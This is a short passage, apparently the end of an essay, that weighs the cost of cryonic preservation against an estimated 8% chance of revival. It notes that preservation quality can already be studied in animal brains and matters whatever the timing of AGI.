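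An 8% chance may be worth the price to someone who would gain centuries of life and has no other use for the money. It is a poor purchase for anyone whose family needs the money, or who would rather not wake among strangers in a world they had no say in. The odds depend on guesses that nobody can yet check, except for the quality of preservation, which researchers can already examine in animal brains. Better preservation would help whether AGI comes early or late, because no later technology can recover information that preservation has destroyed.
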